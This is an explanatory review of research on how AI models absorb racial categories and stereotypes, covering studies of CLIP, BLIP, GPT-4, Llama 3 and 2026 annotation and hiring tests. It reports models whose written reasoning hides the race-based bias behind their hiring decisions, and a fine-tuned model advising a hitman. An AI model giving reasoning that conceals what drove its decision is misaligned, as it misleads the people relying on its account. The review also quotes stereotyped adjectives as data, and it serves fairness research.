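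No published experiment seems to have tested whether a text model can state Brazil's rule while applying the American one. A current assistant could almost certainly explain the difference, since encyclopaedias do, but applying it is harder. Researchers could adapt the questions that Amemiya and colleagues asked American and Brazilian children, and describe a light-skinned girl and her darker brother, who have the same parents and a black grandmother. They would set the story in Salvador and in Chicago, and tell each version in both Portuguese and English. A model that had learned both societies' rules would change its answer with the city. If the answer changed only with the language, the model would be imitating how writers in each language classify people. A model that called both siblings black in every version would have learned the American rule as the children in the study eventually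 did, and would be treating it as true everywhere.

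## Does it matter that a text model has never seen or met anyone?

A program trained only on text has never seen a face, which would weaken the comparison with people if people learn about race by looking at each other. Hirschfeld's French preschoolers, who remembered race from a story but not from pictures, give some reason to doubt that people learn it this way. People blind since birth provide a more direct test.

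### What people blind from birth know about race

*Do Blind People See Race?* (Obasogie, 2010) reports on interviews, mostly by telephone, with 110 blind people. Osagie Obasogie, an American law professor, used only the interviews with the 59 who had been totally blind since birth, because people with partial sight can often see skin colour and people who lose their sight later may remember it. He also asked 16 sighted people most of the same questions, such as how they defined race and what their first memory of it was.

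All the sighted people defined race by visible traits. Most of the blind respondents also said that race was mainly skin colour, and some added hair type or facial structure. Most of the sighted people had expected race to matter less to blind people, and a few thought that a blind person might go by voice or accent. More than half of the blind respondents did use voice to guess a person's race, but only as a clue to how the person looked. A woman whom Obasogie calls Jan said voices helped her answer "What would I see if I looked at you?" Others had guessed wrong and embarrassed themselves, so they distrusted voices but still used them.

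One respondent could say only that "black" meant not white and not Asian, and that the difference had to do with appearance. A text model could learn this much too, since its corpus contains many sentences that contrast these words or use them to describe how people look.

Obasogie considers the objection that blind people are only repeating what sighted people say, which he calls the parrot thesis. Critics often make the same objection to language models. He answers that race affects what blind people do and feel. One respondent had a blind white friend who left the woman he was dating when somebody told him she was Black. Keith, a blind Black man, described people at conventions for the blind who seemed attracted to someone, found a way to touch the person's hair, and then lost interest.

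This is a good answer for people, and part of it applies to models. The image models that retrieved text and pictures in line with their biases were also doing more than repeating phrases. But Obasogie's evidence includes feelings as well as choices. Gina, a white woman, felt strange when she put on dresses she had bought from the estate of a Black woman, and she was ashamed of feeling that way. Nothing in a model's retrieval scores corresponds to that shame.

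### How they learned it

Some respondents learned from ordinary talk. Tony said he thought of race as colour because the people around him used colour words when he was little. Others were taught more explicitly. After Michael talked to a stranger, someone would come over and tell him the stranger's race, and sometimes how to behave towards people of that race or whether to talk to them at all. Mickey's father drove him through a Black neighbourhood, asked whether he noticed a smell, and told him it came partly from rubbish and partly from the people.

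Jan's mother told her she was washing the kitchen counters because the babysitter was Black and Black people smelled. When the babysitter next came, Jan sniffed the counter where her arm had been and decided that her mother was right. She had learned the belief first and then found what seemed to be evidence for it. Another respondent, Carl, claimed as an adult that he could recognise races by smell and attributed the differences to genetically distinct skin oils.

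Much of this teaching was obvious, which seems to count against Omi and Winant. Obasogie thinks sighted children get the same training but don't notice it, because they believe they can simply see race. *Can a Blind Person Be a Racist?*, an excerpt from his later book, describes this as the belief that race "speaks for itself". He also argues that dramatic lessons are only part of this training, and that small, mostly unnoticed everyday interactions add up to what he calls "racial common sense".

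Obasogie says that friends and relatives went out of their way to teach blind children about race, so these children may have received extra lessons because they could not see. In that case, their memories would lead us to overestimate how much explicit teaching sighted children get. Selective memory probably adds to this. When Gina was a child, her father saw her playing in the sea with a Black boy and was so upset that he slipped on a rock and cut his hip badly. An adult asked about race in childhood will remember that day but will have forgotten hundreds of casual remarks.

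### A slower kind of classification

The American sociologist Asia Friedman interviewed 25 blind people, including some who had lost their sight as children or adults, and came to a rather different conclusion. According to the American Sociological Association's *Do Blind People Characterize Others by Their Race* (2015), they generally did not think of race visually. Sighted people instantly assign a race to almost everyone they see. Friedman's respondents pieced together clues over time and often remained unsure. They usually did this only for people they dealt with at length, so they would not normally assign a race to a passer-by.

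Friedman (2016) puts this uncertainty in her title, *There are Two People at Work That I'm Fairly Certain are Black*. CNN (2015) reported that five of the nine respondents who had been blind since birth or early childhood told her they never thought about a person's appearance. Many of the 25 respondents believed that blindness made them less likely to stereotype people. But they classified people by voice and name, and sometimes then drew conclusions about their behaviour or social class. Friedman said that such ideas could come from the news, family, teachers and friends.

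Obasogie disagreed with part of this in a CNN interview. He said that people born blind do think about skin colour and facial features, and that some ask about a person's race before meeting them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different things. Obasogie was mainly interested in what blind people think race is, and Friedman in how they decide a particular person's race. A blind woman can believe that race is skin colour without knowing what colour her new colleague is. The studies do conflict over whether people blind from birth think about appearance, and Obasogie's sample is larger, with 59 people to Friedman's nine. The finding that matters most for a text model is that both studies found racial stereotypes among people who could not see.

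In their 2016 essay *Blinded by Sight*, Omi and Winant reviewed Obasogie's book of the same main title. They agreed that he had refuted the idea of colourblindness, but warned against neglecting the body. In their view, racial formation always involves a tension between the social construction of race and its physical side. This applies to blind people too, since other people look at and touch their bodies. A text model gets information about bodies only from descriptions.

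So sight is not necessary for learning racial categories or stereotypes. But these interviews cannot show that words alone are enough, because the respondents also heard people's voices, went to school and had parents who got angry. They could test what they heard, as Jan did, however badly. They also had people like Michael's acquaintances, who noticed what he was missing and told him. Most writers, by contrast, assume their readers already know roughly what they know, and leave that shared knowledge out.

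### What writers leave out

People breathe all the time but rarely write about it, because everyone already knows it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out that much research on extracting knowledge from text had tacitly assumed there was no such gap.

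How often a claim appears in text can be a misleading guide to the world, though slides by Rudinger (2017) show why relying on it is tempting. A program called KNEXT found 107 pieces of textual evidence that the earth goes round the sun and 50 that the sun goes round the earth, so believing the more frequent claim gives the right answer. But if murders get more coverage than breathing, the same method would suggest that people murder each other more often than they breathe.

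A program can sometimes learn what texts leave unsaid, though. KNEXT inferred from the sentence "The man put his hands in his pockets" that a person may have hands. Hardly anyone would write that down, but the sentence makes no sense otherwise. Likewise, a novelist may never mention a character's race but write that she blushed, or burned after ten minutes in the sun, and most readers will take the character to be white.

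More data will not necessarily fill the gaps. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines what people leave out of image captions and how this affects the models trained on them. Colour is one of the easier cases. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because they expect bananas to be yellow, but a model can learn yellow from other objects and apply it to bananas. "Black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions and "white" in 3%, so neither word is rare.

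Many of those captions describe things like shoes, however, and colour words mean something different when they refer to race. A black horse is about the same colour as black shoes, but a Black person is not, and no white person is as white as paper. A model therefore has to learn the racial meanings from captions about people, and writers tend to leave "white" out of those.

### The default person

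Linguists describe this habit with the term markedness. In a pair such as "lion" and "lioness", the second word is marked because it has an extra ending and a narrower meaning, while "lion" can also stand for the whole species. The idea began in the study of speech sounds, and later writers applied it to social groups. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, quote the linguist Deborah Tannen's remark that the unmarked form "carries the meaning that goes without saying", which could also describe common sense as Gramsci understood it.

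To find out whom CLIP treats as unmarked, Wolfe and Caliskan used FairFace, a collection of 86,744 photographs that crowdworkers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups. CLIP matched each photograph against "a photo of a person" and seven labels that named a group. "Person" was the best match for 47.9% of White people, at most 5.0% of Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people, and nearly 17% of Middle Eastern people, whom American official statistics have traditionally counted as white.

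Gender made a difference too. CLIP ranked "person" above the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. It ranked "person" above the racial labels for at least 40% of White men in every age group, but for fewer than 15% of Black women at any age.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) later tested CLIP with a simpler pair of labels, "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". CLIP scored the label that doesn't mention race higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three datasets. The result is therefore fairly robust, although its size depends on the photographs.

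The mix of people in the images may also be a cause. Girrbach and colleagues found that White people were the largest identified group in LAION-400M, at about 28% of all the people their software detected and about four times the next largest group, Black people. If caption writers had called everyone "a person" equally often, the word would still have appeared most often beside White faces. The hypodescent experiment, in which White faces matched "White" and "person" about equally well, suggests that it also matters that captions leave whiteness unmentioned. Nobody has separated the two effects by training one model on captions that name everyone's race and another on captions that name nobody's.

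CLIP suggests that sight would not solve the problem. It was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and still learned which people to call simply "a person", because humans had chosen the words in the captions.

### Who counts as American

The same default extends to nationality. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about images and captions them. They used portraits of 597 volunteers recruited in the United States who had stated their own race. The table shows how often BLIP answered yes to "Is this person an American?" and the highest rate at which its captions mentioned race, across five settings for how varied its wording could be.

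| Volunteers | BLIP answered "yes" | Highest share of captions mentioning race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 96.7% | 0% |
| Black | 68.5% | 18.3% |
| Latino | 61.1% | only when BLIP took them for Asian or Black |
| Asian | 2.8% | 36.7% |

When the researchers asked BLIP which state each person lived in, its answer was "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers and an American state, usually New York, for every White volunteer. When its captions mentioned a Black person's race, they nearly always used "African American", but no caption used "Asian American".

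These portraits gave BLIP few clues to nationality, since everyone wore the same grey shirt against a white background. A sensible answer would have been that a face cannot show a person's nationality. BLIP could produce answers other than yes and no, but did not here. Its answers resemble a finding from human psychology that the researchers set out to test in machines. In a 2005 study, Americans paired American symbols more easily with White faces than with Asian ones, although they said that all groups deserved equal treatment.

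The researchers also had an image generator guided by CLIP alter each portrait to fit the words "an American person". It lightened the skin of the Black volunteers by an average of 35%, measured by the brightness of the forehead, and later added flags and bald eagles. White volunteers' skin also became 16% brighter, so some of the change may come from a general tendency of the generator to brighten skin. BLIP and CLIP are old models, and a current assistant might well decline to guess, but the association could still affect what it writes when nobody has asked about race.

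### Learning from silence

A small example shows how a text model could learn a default that no writer states. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper writes about 1,000 local people, 600 of them white and 400 Black. Reporters mention race for half of the Black people and for 1% of the white people:

| | White | Black | White share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the paper | 600 | 400 | 60% |
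| Race mentioned | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| Race not mentioned | 594 | 200 | 75% |

Three out of four people without a racial label are therefore white, compared with three out of five people in the paper as a whole. The model cannot learn this directly, because nothing labels those 794 people. But their names, streets and sunburns will often resemble those of the few people whom reporters do call white. A model trained to continue such stories will learn to leave race out when the details suggest a white person, and to mention it more often when they suggest a Black person. If a user then asks for a story about "a man", the man will probably have the details that usually appear when race isn't mentioned.

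The same newspaper would mislead a model that counted labels. Of the 206 people whose race it mentions, 97% are Black. Training would make "Black man" far more likely than "white man" after the words "a local", although the paper covers more white people. The same labelling habits can therefore make white people seem to be everyone if the model goes by the unlabelled people, or almost nobody if it goes by the labels.

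Tests of generated text have found the first of these effects. In Marked Personas, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT models describe imaginary people from various groups. Descriptions of marked groups contained distinctive words linked to stereotypes or to treating people as outsiders, while descriptions of unmarked groups used more neutral words. The prompts named the group each time, so the models had learned not only when to omit a label but also to write as though some groups needed more explanation than others.

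Text models can pass such defaults on to image generators, many of which first have a language model rewrite the user's request in more detail. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) measures how much more the rewriter elaborates when a request specifies a cultural context than when it is in English and names no country. The paper treats the plain English request as the default, so it measures how far other cultures depart from that default but doesn't identify whom the default resembles. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reviews earlier work on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which found that the prompt "a person" produced images most similar to light-skinned Western men.

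There is weaker evidence that models misjudge the size of racial groups because text often leaves race unmentioned. Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to select the 108 portraits that best matched "a photo of someone who lives in" each American state. Differences between states in the racial mix of the selected portraits followed the census fairly well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.90 depending on the group. But the selections generally included too many Black and Asian people and too few White people. Captions that mention race mainly for minorities could produce this error. The test's design could also produce it, because each of the four racial groups supplied a quarter of the available portraits, so random selection would have made every state about a quarter Asian.

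How well a model's probabilities estimate the world depends on how writers chose what to report. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains this with a coin. If a text makes clear that someone reports every toss, a model's probabilities for heads and tails should match the coin's, but otherwise they may reflect which results people choose to report. A hospital form that requires an entry for race is like the first case, and a newspaper is like the second. A model trained on both could learn fairly accurate numbers from the forms and still follow the newspaper's choices when it writes a story.

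## Is it true that models are given no explicit instruction about race?

Language models receive explicit instruction about race, both from texts in the corpus and from their developers in post-training. Omi and Winant's phrase "without obvious teaching" therefore describes only part of how a model learns about race. Post-training strongly affects what models write when race is plainly the subject, but has much less effect when a prompt only hints at race, for instance through dialect. It may also be why models favoured Black candidates in several recent hiring tests.

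### Lessons about race in the corpus

A large web corpus is likely to contain encyclopaedia articles on the one-drop rule, official definitions of census categories, racist tracts, and scholarship that lists stereotypes in order to criticise them. It probably contains Omi and Winant's passage too, because so many people have quoted it. People wrote these texts to teach readers something about race. Pretraining treats them like any other text, but a model can learn things from their explicit statements that it could hardly learn from ordinary usage, such as the fraction of ancestry that made Susie Phipps black under Louisiana law.

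Nobody seems to have measured how much of a corpus consists of such statements, and it would be hard to decide what to count. One hard case is "Mock Ebonics", online parodies of African American English, which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) mention in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The parodies are obviously contemptuous, but their writers are trying to be funny rather than to teach anything.

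Corpora also contain corrections of stereotypes, but how much these help is debatable. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that training on text gives a model no basis for telling acceptable generalisations from unacceptable ones. He gives three statements about American nurses. Nurses are healthcare workers, which is true by definition. They are likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, because most of them are women, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three statements correspond to patterns in how people use the word "nurse", and nothing in those patterns marks the last one as one to avoid.

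This is convincing for simple counts of words, but a large model can also learn from sentences that object to this assumption about women at parties. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference between a fact and a prejudice, but he denies that this ability keeps the prejudice out of its other judgements. Experiments can test that claim.

### Adding hateful text on purpose

Developers commonly filter hateful text out of a corpus before training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added it instead. They trained a series of small models on C4, a filtered web corpus, mixed with posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. Across the series, they raised the proportion of 4chan text in steps from 0 to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text the same.

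The base models wrote more toxic text as the proportion rose to 20%. They also became better at recognising toxic statements, and their toxicity became easier to reduce afterwards. The table shows their average toxicity, from 0 to 100, when they continued texts about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
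| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal numbers, while it writes, away from a direction that corresponds to toxicity. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. Adding hateful text helped only up to a proportion of 10%, above which toxicity under steering rose again.

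Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very few examples of toxic text mixes up toxicity with unrelated features, so a developer cannot suppress toxicity without damaging those features. If so, a corpus without racist writing would make a model less openly racist at first but harder to correct. The evidence comes from small models and concerns toxicity in general. It was scored with Perspective API, which detects hostile wording and may miss a politely expressed stereotype.

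### The developers' written rules

Developers' most explicit instructions about race concern how a model should treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company also uses it to train them. It says Claude should refuse if a business that deploys it asks for help discriminating illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics, which in American law include race. Claude should also consider "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and the protection of vulnerable groups, among other values, when a request could cause harm. The document also warns against highly discriminatory jokes, which could hurt people and embarrass Anthropic.

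OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" among the default behaviours. The February 2025 version had separate rules against hateful content directed at protected groups and in favour of fairness, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the formal framework for how its models should behave. ConductAtlas' *Bias evaluation to avoid stereotypes in content* records a statement on OpenAI's safety page in September 2026 that the company evaluates content to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

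These rules are all too general to specify who counts as Black or which ideas about Black people are stereotypes. A model can follow a rule against stereotypes only if it has already learned from the corpus what the stereotypes are, so the explicit instruction depends on the racial common sense it is supposed to correct.

### How ratings and principles change a model

Resnik describes the usual method of training on people's ratings. The pretrained model writes several answers to each of many requests, and people rate or rank the answers following the developers' instructions. The developers train a second program to predict these ratings, then adjust the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The raters have a good deal of discretion. For an early system, OpenAI told them that harmful output included "abusive, threatening, or offensive language", but left them to decide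 what was offensive. Resnik objects that this replaces biases absorbed from an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller group.

Developers can replace some human ratings with a model's choices based on written principles. One principle in a list from Anthropic (2023) is to choose the response that most respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". The model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits the principle, and the developers then train on these choices much as they would on human ratings.

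Developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because otherwise training can produce gibberish that happens to get a high predicted rating. With that penalty, the ideal result for any given request is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(predicted rating / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. As an invented example, suppose a pretrained model asked to describe Black people is three times as likely to answer "lazy" as "brilliant". The predicted rating is −1 for "lazy" and +1 for "brilliant", and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the probability of "brilliant" by e², or about 7.4, and that of "lazy" by e⁻², or about 0.14, before rescaling. "Brilliant" is then about 18 times as likely as "lazy".

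Suppose someone shows the model a message in African American English and asks what the writer is like. If no rater considered this kind of request, the predicted ratings for "lazy" and "brilliant" may be the same. Training then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so "lazy" remains three times as likely as "brilliant".

The formula simplifies real training, in which the model uses the same internal numbers for both requests, so training on one can change its response to the other. The effects can also spread much further than developers expect. Resnik cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write malicious code, after which one of them advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. The formula therefore shows how post-training could correct direct answers and leave indirect judgements unchanged, but only tests of actual models can establish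 whether it does.

### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, the variety that Deas and colleagues call African American Language, together with translations into Standardized American English. One of them begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The standard version begins "I am so happy". They put each tweet into an opening such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race. For each adjective, the score was:

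score = average of log [ probability after the African American English version / probability after the standard version ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after a tweet in African American English and 0.002 after its translation, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English. Because people who speak differently may also write about different things, the researchers also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

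The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 most associated with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The negative adjectives are covert stereotypes, which appear in judgements made from a racial cue but not in answers to direct questions.

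American psychologists have asked people to choose adjectives for racial groups since 1933, so Hofmann and colleagues could compare the models with earlier generations. The models' covert stereotypes matched the answers from 1933 best and those from 2012 worst. They were also more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people, but that comparison is shaky because the people described a group to a researcher, whereas the models completed a sentence about the writer of one tweet. People might also choose more negative adjectives if they judged tweets.

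Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to), were enough to produce the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They also tested whether models react badly to any informal or non-standard English, but neither other dialects nor other departures from the standard explained the results.

The researchers then tested how dialect affected the models' decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English less with jobs in general, and least with being a psychologist, professor or economist. The jobs they associated most with the dialect included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it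 was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so the high rates for both dialects come from forcing a choice between two verdicts, and only the differences between the rates are informative about dialect.

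To see what human ratings had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such ratings. They scored the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The direct descriptions of African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two widened because the direct descriptions improved. GPT-3.5 may also have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings.

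Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what developers look for. Everyone knows about open racism, so developers filter it from the corpus and raters mark it down. Few developers or raters think about prejudice against a dialect, and nobody had taken steps to remove it. This fits the formula for training on ratings, which changes only answers whose predicted ratings differ.

### Pairing words with "black" and "white"

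Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap with a written version of the Implicit Association Test. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025. GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of bias. When a question about people did not contain enough information for an answer, it correctly answered that there was not enough in 98% of cases. Bai and colleagues instead gave models a list of words and asked them to write "black" or "white" after each one. They scored the result as:

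bias = share of the "black" words that are negative + share of the "white" words that are positive − 1

In a typical reply, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for the maximum score of 1. If six of the eight words in each group had matched the stereotype, the score would have been 0.5. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. The bias was strongest for race and tended to be greater in larger models.

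The scores may exaggerate the strength of the association. A model that recognises the list as a mixture of good and bad words will probably sort it that way and then have to label each group, so even a slight preference for one arrangement can produce a perfect score. "Black" and "white" also name colours, and English speakers write of black moods and white lies without thinking of race.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. This comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because both versions had the same pretraining. In direct questions, the models had to agree or disagree that, for example, black is related to "revolver". In indirect questions, they had to pair "black" and "white" with weapons, guilt or unpleasant words.

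| Prompt | Base version | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Word pairing, "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the direct questions and 50% on the pairings. By that standard, post-training made the model much less biased in its direct answers but much more biased in its pairings. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model paired the Black names with negative words in only 38.5% of cases, less often than chance. When they instead kept the colour words and stated that they were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test.

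This suggests that the post-trained model was treating "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues checked this in a smaller version of Llama 3 by copying the internal numbers for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the copied numbers made "colour" the likelier answer, while numbers copied from names made "race" likelier. The base version favoured "race" only slightly. Sun and colleagues propose that when a model fails to register race, what it learned in post-training about avoiding racial bias is not triggered.

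They tested this by training the smaller model on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each paired with an answer that treated the words as racial terms. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and biased answers to direct questions also fell. However, the smaller model had given biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions before this training, so it was already more biased than the large model.

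The experiments show that post-training can change how a model interprets an ambiguous word, but they are weaker evidence that post-training strengthens a racial stereotype. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, so a remark about a black mood might qualify. The results for names suggest that this model had learned to avoid the stereotype whenever race was clear. The tweets Hofmann and colleagues used don't have this problem, because they contain no words whose colour meaning could explain the results.

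### Nineteen models in early 2026

Developers have since replaced all the models used in these tests. The largest recent study is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Researchers and companies increasingly use models for this kind of labelling.

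One experiment inserted names into 211 short biographies and collected just over 4 million judgements. The other used 35 pairs of texts with the same content in standard and African American English. The table shows the average change across the models in the proportion of "yes" answers when the name or dialect suggested a Black person. A gap of −0.774 means the proportion fell by about 77 percentage points, as when a model calls 90% of the standard English texts professional but only 13% of the African American English texts.

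| Question | Black name | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker? | | −0.688 |
| Would you hire this person? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Angry? | | +0.153 |

All 19 models rated the dialect texts as less professional, less educated, less hireable and angrier. The gap in professionalism is the largest but perhaps the least troubling, because Americans conventionally use "professional" for standard English, so a low rating may describe the language rather than the speaker. The lower ratings for hireability and self-discipline are harder to excuse. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and they may contain more of those features than people normally use. Since Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more dialect features, real messages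 might produce smaller gaps.

The effects of names were much weaker. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, only 116 showed a statistically significant difference. But the differences often went in the same direction in nearly every model. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, though by only 0.012 on average. People with Asian names were rated higher for intelligence and lower for confidence and sociability, a combination that research has also found in how Americans stereotype Asian colleagues.

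Hiring was the one clear exception to this pattern of small penalties. All the models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, and people with Arab names as more hireable still. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, employers had favored applicants with white names over those with Black names.

### Hiring tests that favour Black candidates

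Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the same direction in a more realistic task. They changed the names on real résumés from IT workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally.

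The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Adding details about Meta, for example, increased the difference for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. The bias remained when the researchers deleted phrases that might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, such as Meta's mention of people from all backgrounds.

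Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before they answered, the bias disappeared, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading it would not have noticed the bias.

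Even without names to signal race, some open models favoured candidates from the alumni networks of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over similar candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The bias fell sharply when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal numbers that corresponded to race. This suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though the models may also have responded to other things a college suggests about a candidate, such as prestige.

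Other hiring tests have produced smaller or different effects. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study that found race and gender differences of only 1–2%, and a benchmark in which models were biased against men. Bai and colleagues found the opposite racial bias in GPT-4. After writing profiles of a Black and a white candidate, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive position.

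### Why the direction varies

| Cue to race | Judgement | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Character, jobs, verdicts | Against speakers of African American English | Hofmann and colleagues |
| Dialect | Whether to hire | Against speakers of African American English | Törnberg |
| Name | Whether to hire | Slightly for Black names | Törnberg |
| Name | Self-discipline | Slightly against Black names | Törnberg |
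| Name or college | Whether to interview | For Black candidates | Karvonen and Marks |
| Name | Who should get which job | Against Black candidates | Bai and colleagues |
| The word "black" | Pairing with good or bad words | Against "black" | Sun and colleagues |

Dialect produced the most consistent bias against Black people. Törnberg suggests that this is because some kinds of bias are easier to notice than others. Anyone who checks a model for racism will think of comparing names like Lakisha and Emily. A lower score for Lakisha immediately looks like bias, but a lower score for a message in dialect may look like a fair judgment of the writing. Developers would then correct the bias based on names, perhaps too far, and leave the bias based on dialect uncorrected.

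The question asked matters as well as the racial cue. Discrimination in hiring is illegal and well known, so post-training probably includes many examples of it. Few people would think to check whether a model considers Black people less self-disciplined. This could explain why the same 19 models rated Black names higher for hiring and lower for self-discipline.

It is less obvious why Bai and colleagues got the opposite result from Karvonen and Marks with names and jobs. GPT-4 had to distribute two unequal jobs between two people, so it could favour the white candidate without rejecting anyone. The later models had to accept or reject one candidate at a time, after a warning about discrimination. They were also newer, and developers may have changed how they train models since GPT-4. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both tasks to the same models, with and without the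 warning.

The idea that post-training overcorrects is plausible but unproven, since neither Törnberg nor Karvonen and Marks compared models before and after it. Testing base models with the same résumés would be fairly simple. No one seems to have published a comparable test of models released later in 2026, so it is unclear whether the penalty for dialect has shrunk.

### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

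People can also state one view of a group and act on another. In 1989 the American psychologist Patricia Devine explained this by distinguishing between knowing a stereotype and believing it. White students could describe the common stereotype of Black people equally well whether they scored high or low on a test of prejudice. Devine then exposed students to words related to the stereotype that they could not consciously read. Afterwards, both groups judged an ambiguous character to be more hostile. But the less prejudiced students rejected the stereotype when they wrote down their own thoughts about Black people.

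Devine concluded that people learn the stereotype in childhood, before they can question it, and that it comes to mind automatically. Those who later reject it have to override it deliberately, as they would break a habit. A model's training looks similar, with pretraining corresponding to childhood and post-training to the later beliefs. The similarity would explain why GPT-4 produced warm descriptions of African Americans but harsh associations with their dialect. Bai and colleagues based their tests on this tradition in psychology, though they warn against treating models as people.

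The parallel between the students and models is weakest on endorsement. The less prejudiced students had come to believe that the stereotype was wrong, and a student who noticed that it had influenced a judgement could apply that belief to the new case. A model's polite answer to a direct question shows that raters or written principles favoured such answers, but it is poor evidence that the model holds a general view that its other judgements violate.

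Deliberation also affects models differently from people. On Devine's account, people who reject a stereotype should be less influenced by it when they have time to think. Written reasoning removed the bias in some of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests but not in others, and where the bias remained, the reasoning did not mention race. The bias favoured Black candidates, so a failure to suppress the old stereotype does not explain it.

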